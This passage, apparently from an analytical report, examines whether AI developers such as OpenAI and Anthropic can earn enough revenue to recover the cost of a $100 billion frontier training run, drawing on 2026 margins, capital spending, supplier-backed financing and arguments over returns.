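yearly revenue = cost of the run ÷ (gross margin × years before the model is replaced)

The table applies this to a run with a rental or amortised cost of $100 billion. It leaves out staff, experiments and all other research.

| Gross margin | Replaced after 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
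|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,000 billion a year | $667 billion | $333 billion | $167 billion |
| 44% | $682 billion a year | $455 billion | $227 billion | $114 billion |
| 60% | $500 billion a year | $333 billion | $167 billion | $83 billion |
| 75% | $400 billion a year | $267 billion | $133 billion | $67 billion |

Over the ranges shown, the model's lifetime matters more than the margin. The top left corner is close to what OpenAI experienced with GPT-5. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI took in $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Serving customers, including those who paid nothing, cost about $4 billion in compute, so the gross margin was about 30%. The remaining $2 billion fell short of the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. At that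 pace, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover that spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Sevilla and his co-authors acknowledge that the choice of those four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the work also went into later models. But the estimate casts doubt on the claim by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that each model pays for itself and the company loses money only because of the cost of the next one.

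The required revenue is much higher if it must also cover the rest of the research budget. If the final run uses a tenth of R&D compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a $100 billion run implies $1 trillion of spending on R&D compute. At a 60% margin, a company would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue to recover that in a year. If the final run uses half of R&D compute, the company would need $333 billion.

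The revenue needed is far lower if $100 billion is the price of the cluster. Such a cluster has about 2.6 gigawatts of IT power, so at a rent of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, a three-month run costs about $6.5 billion to $8.5 billion. At the same margin, a developer could recover that cost with revenue of $11 billion to $14 billion. If the model disappoints, the owner can also use the chips to serve customers or train another model, whereas renting leaves a developer with no chips to reuse.

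These calculations credit a model with all the revenue it earns, although some customers would have paid for the previous model anyway. An investor should care about the difference the new model makes to revenue. That is hard to measure when companies are competing, because a company that doesn't release a better model may lose the customers it already has.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue and losses are now public because it sold shares on the stock market in November. OpenAI's figures come from press reports, including The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

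| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over a year | almost 3-fold | 12-fold |
| Operating result | not reported | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Sales through partners | not counted in full | counted in full |

The last row overstates the gap in revenue because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep part of the money. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) at $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual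 figure was about $50 billion. If the same ratio held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method.

The difference in losses is harder to explain away, although the two companies may adjust their results differently. Anthropic's adjusted losses exclude share-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations. Its headline losses are much larger, but they are a poor measure of its spending, because $34 billion of the $42 billion it lost in 2025 was an accounting charge, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

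In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for all its research and training. This profit is stronger evidence for the financing loop than GPT-5 is against it, because it accounts for the whole company's costs and doesn't require guessing which research belongs to which model. But the training runs included in those costs were far smaller than $100 billion.

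Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would reach an annualised $167 billion in the second quarter of 2027. At 10% a quarter, it would take until early 2029. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes the impression this gives and says its revenue is growing rapidly.

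### Where the capital comes from

Anthropic could already pay for one $100 billion run without waiting for more revenue. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale at the same time brought the proceeds to $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At the end of September, the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which brings the total to about $266 billion.

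Much of this money is already committed. According to Rijo, Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion over roughly two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year. In September, Dina put the total at $518 billion, most of which Anthropic could not cancel. A developer with such commitments would still owe these payments if it spent $100 billion on one run and the model failed.

The largest technology companies have far more to spend. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year and Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) counts more than $3 trillion in future commitments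 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so the companies couldn't spend it all on training next year.

These companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but they are becoming less able to do so. Epoch AI compares their capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Spending has been growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, so spending was on course to overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Amazon's operations were generating 30% more cash than before, but the company spent almost all of that cash. By October, free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta was negative.

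Companies have turned to outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards large leases, which let a company use a data centre without paying for its construction up front.

Developers with short financial records can borrow with help from their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and principal. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the loans.

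Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't support, which they consider riskier. Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid after the others. At these rates, interest on $100 billion of debt would be $5.75 billion or $8.5 billion a year, either of which is small compared with the price of the chips.

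Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google provides similar support for the rent. Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for a construction plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Two packages of that size would be about enough to pay for a $100 billion cluster. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several developers by the end of 2028.

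Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. But The Information reports that a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda sees capital as the main bottleneck. These smaller cloud companies lack the cash of Amazon or Google, so they may well find money harder to get. The panel also discussed a much larger sum, up to $7 trillion of construction by 2030, while Epoch AI examined $50 billion of debt.

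Supplier support is weaker than it appears from a single deal, because Broadcom and Google also earn money from the AI boom. If demand collapsed, they would lose sales at the same time as lenders asked them to cover the losses, so their promises would be worth least at that point.

### How little of the money goes to one run

Renting the chips for GPT-6 Astra's final run would cost about $1.5 billion, or 0.2% of the large companies' capital spending in 2026. Most of the chips these companies buy serve customers, run experiments, or do work unrelated to frontier models, such as choosing advertisements. Part of the 2026 spending also goes toward computing capacity that will come online in later years. Patel says, for example, that Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

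A $100 billion cluster would take 13% of this year's capital spending, or less than half of Amazon's budget. A six-month run with $100 billion of rent would need sites costing $600 billion to $760 billion, which is most or nearly all of this year's total.

In the analysts' forecasts that Vanguard collects, spending rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays near $1.2 trillion until 2030. Steady spending roughly equals the yearly cost of the industry's compute. If one developer used 15% of that compute, put half of its share into R&D and put a tenth of the R&D compute into final runs, it would spend $9 billion a year on final runs. To spend $100 billion on a single model, it would need about a third of the industry's compute and would have to put a quarter of that into the model.

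Spending could exceed these forecasts. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, so analysts' figures for 2030 are weak evidence of a plateau. But a $100 billion run would also require developers to put a far larger share of their spending into a single run than they do now.

### The dispute over returns

Optimists compare the cost with the value of human work. $167 billion is only a third of one percent of the world's yearly wages, which Shulman puts at $50 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimates that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, they would bring in about $140 billion a year. He expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion of yearly AI revenue around mid-2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached that level alone, but their combined yearly revenue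 rate is above $100 billion.

He also points to earlier investment booms. American telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of a year's GDP. These cases show that investors will pay for construction on this scale, but both booms ended in crashes in which many of them lost their money. The railways and cables remained useful afterwards, whereas a trained model loses its value much faster.

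The venture capitalist Cahn argued in 2025, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, that only AGI could justify the 100 to 250 gigawatts of data centres then being planned. These would cost roughly $4 trillion to $10 trillion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, whereas a $100 billion cluster needs about 3 gigawatts. Cahn also thought that progress in AI had slowed, and when he wrote, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $12 billion and Anthropic's about $5 billion. Both revenue and capabilities have since grown much faster than his argument assumed. His broader worry about whether the spending can be justified still applies to the largest plans, since spending is rising too.

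Cheaper models are a more immediate threat. Deutsche Bank found in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about $3.25 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 5 cents, according to 董静's Chinese-language account of the bank's note. The bank thinks the cheaper model does almost as well on about 90% of everyday tasks. It expects customers to watch their spending more closely as developers charge by use. Uber used up its AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month.

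Anthropic's results don't yet show customers leaving for this reason. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But a company with growing sales can still fail to recover the cost of a $100 billion run if competition keeps its margin low.

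Whether revenue can pay for such runs depends heavily on how much of AI's value developers can keep. If developers could charge only ten cents for work worth a dollar in wages, AI would have to do 3.3% of the world's paid work to generate $167 billion of revenue, and about a third of the world's paid work to cover a full research budget of $1 trillion. Investors could therefore lose money even if optimists are right about the value of automation, because customers and rival developers may capture most of the gains.

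Chip lifetimes add to the disagreement. The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips last three years or less, while many companies spread their cost over a longer period. A $100 billion cluster costs $20 billion a year if spread over five years and about $33 billion a year if spread over three. The shortage Patel describes has kept older chips valuable so far, but Burry's figure becomes more plausible if factories catch up with demand or demand falls.

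Anthropic's valuation assumes enough revenue to pay for a very large training run. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. At PitchBook's estimate of the current margin, 44%, that revenue would leave $152 billion to $198 billion after the cost of serving customers. A $100 billion run would take between half and two thirds of this, before spending on staff and other research. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in November, less than the $2 trillion expected earlier, but still enough to imply that they expect even more revenue than the $965 billion valuation required. PitchBook estimates that if the margin fell below 35%, the shares would be worth 70% to 81% less than at the $965 billion valuation.
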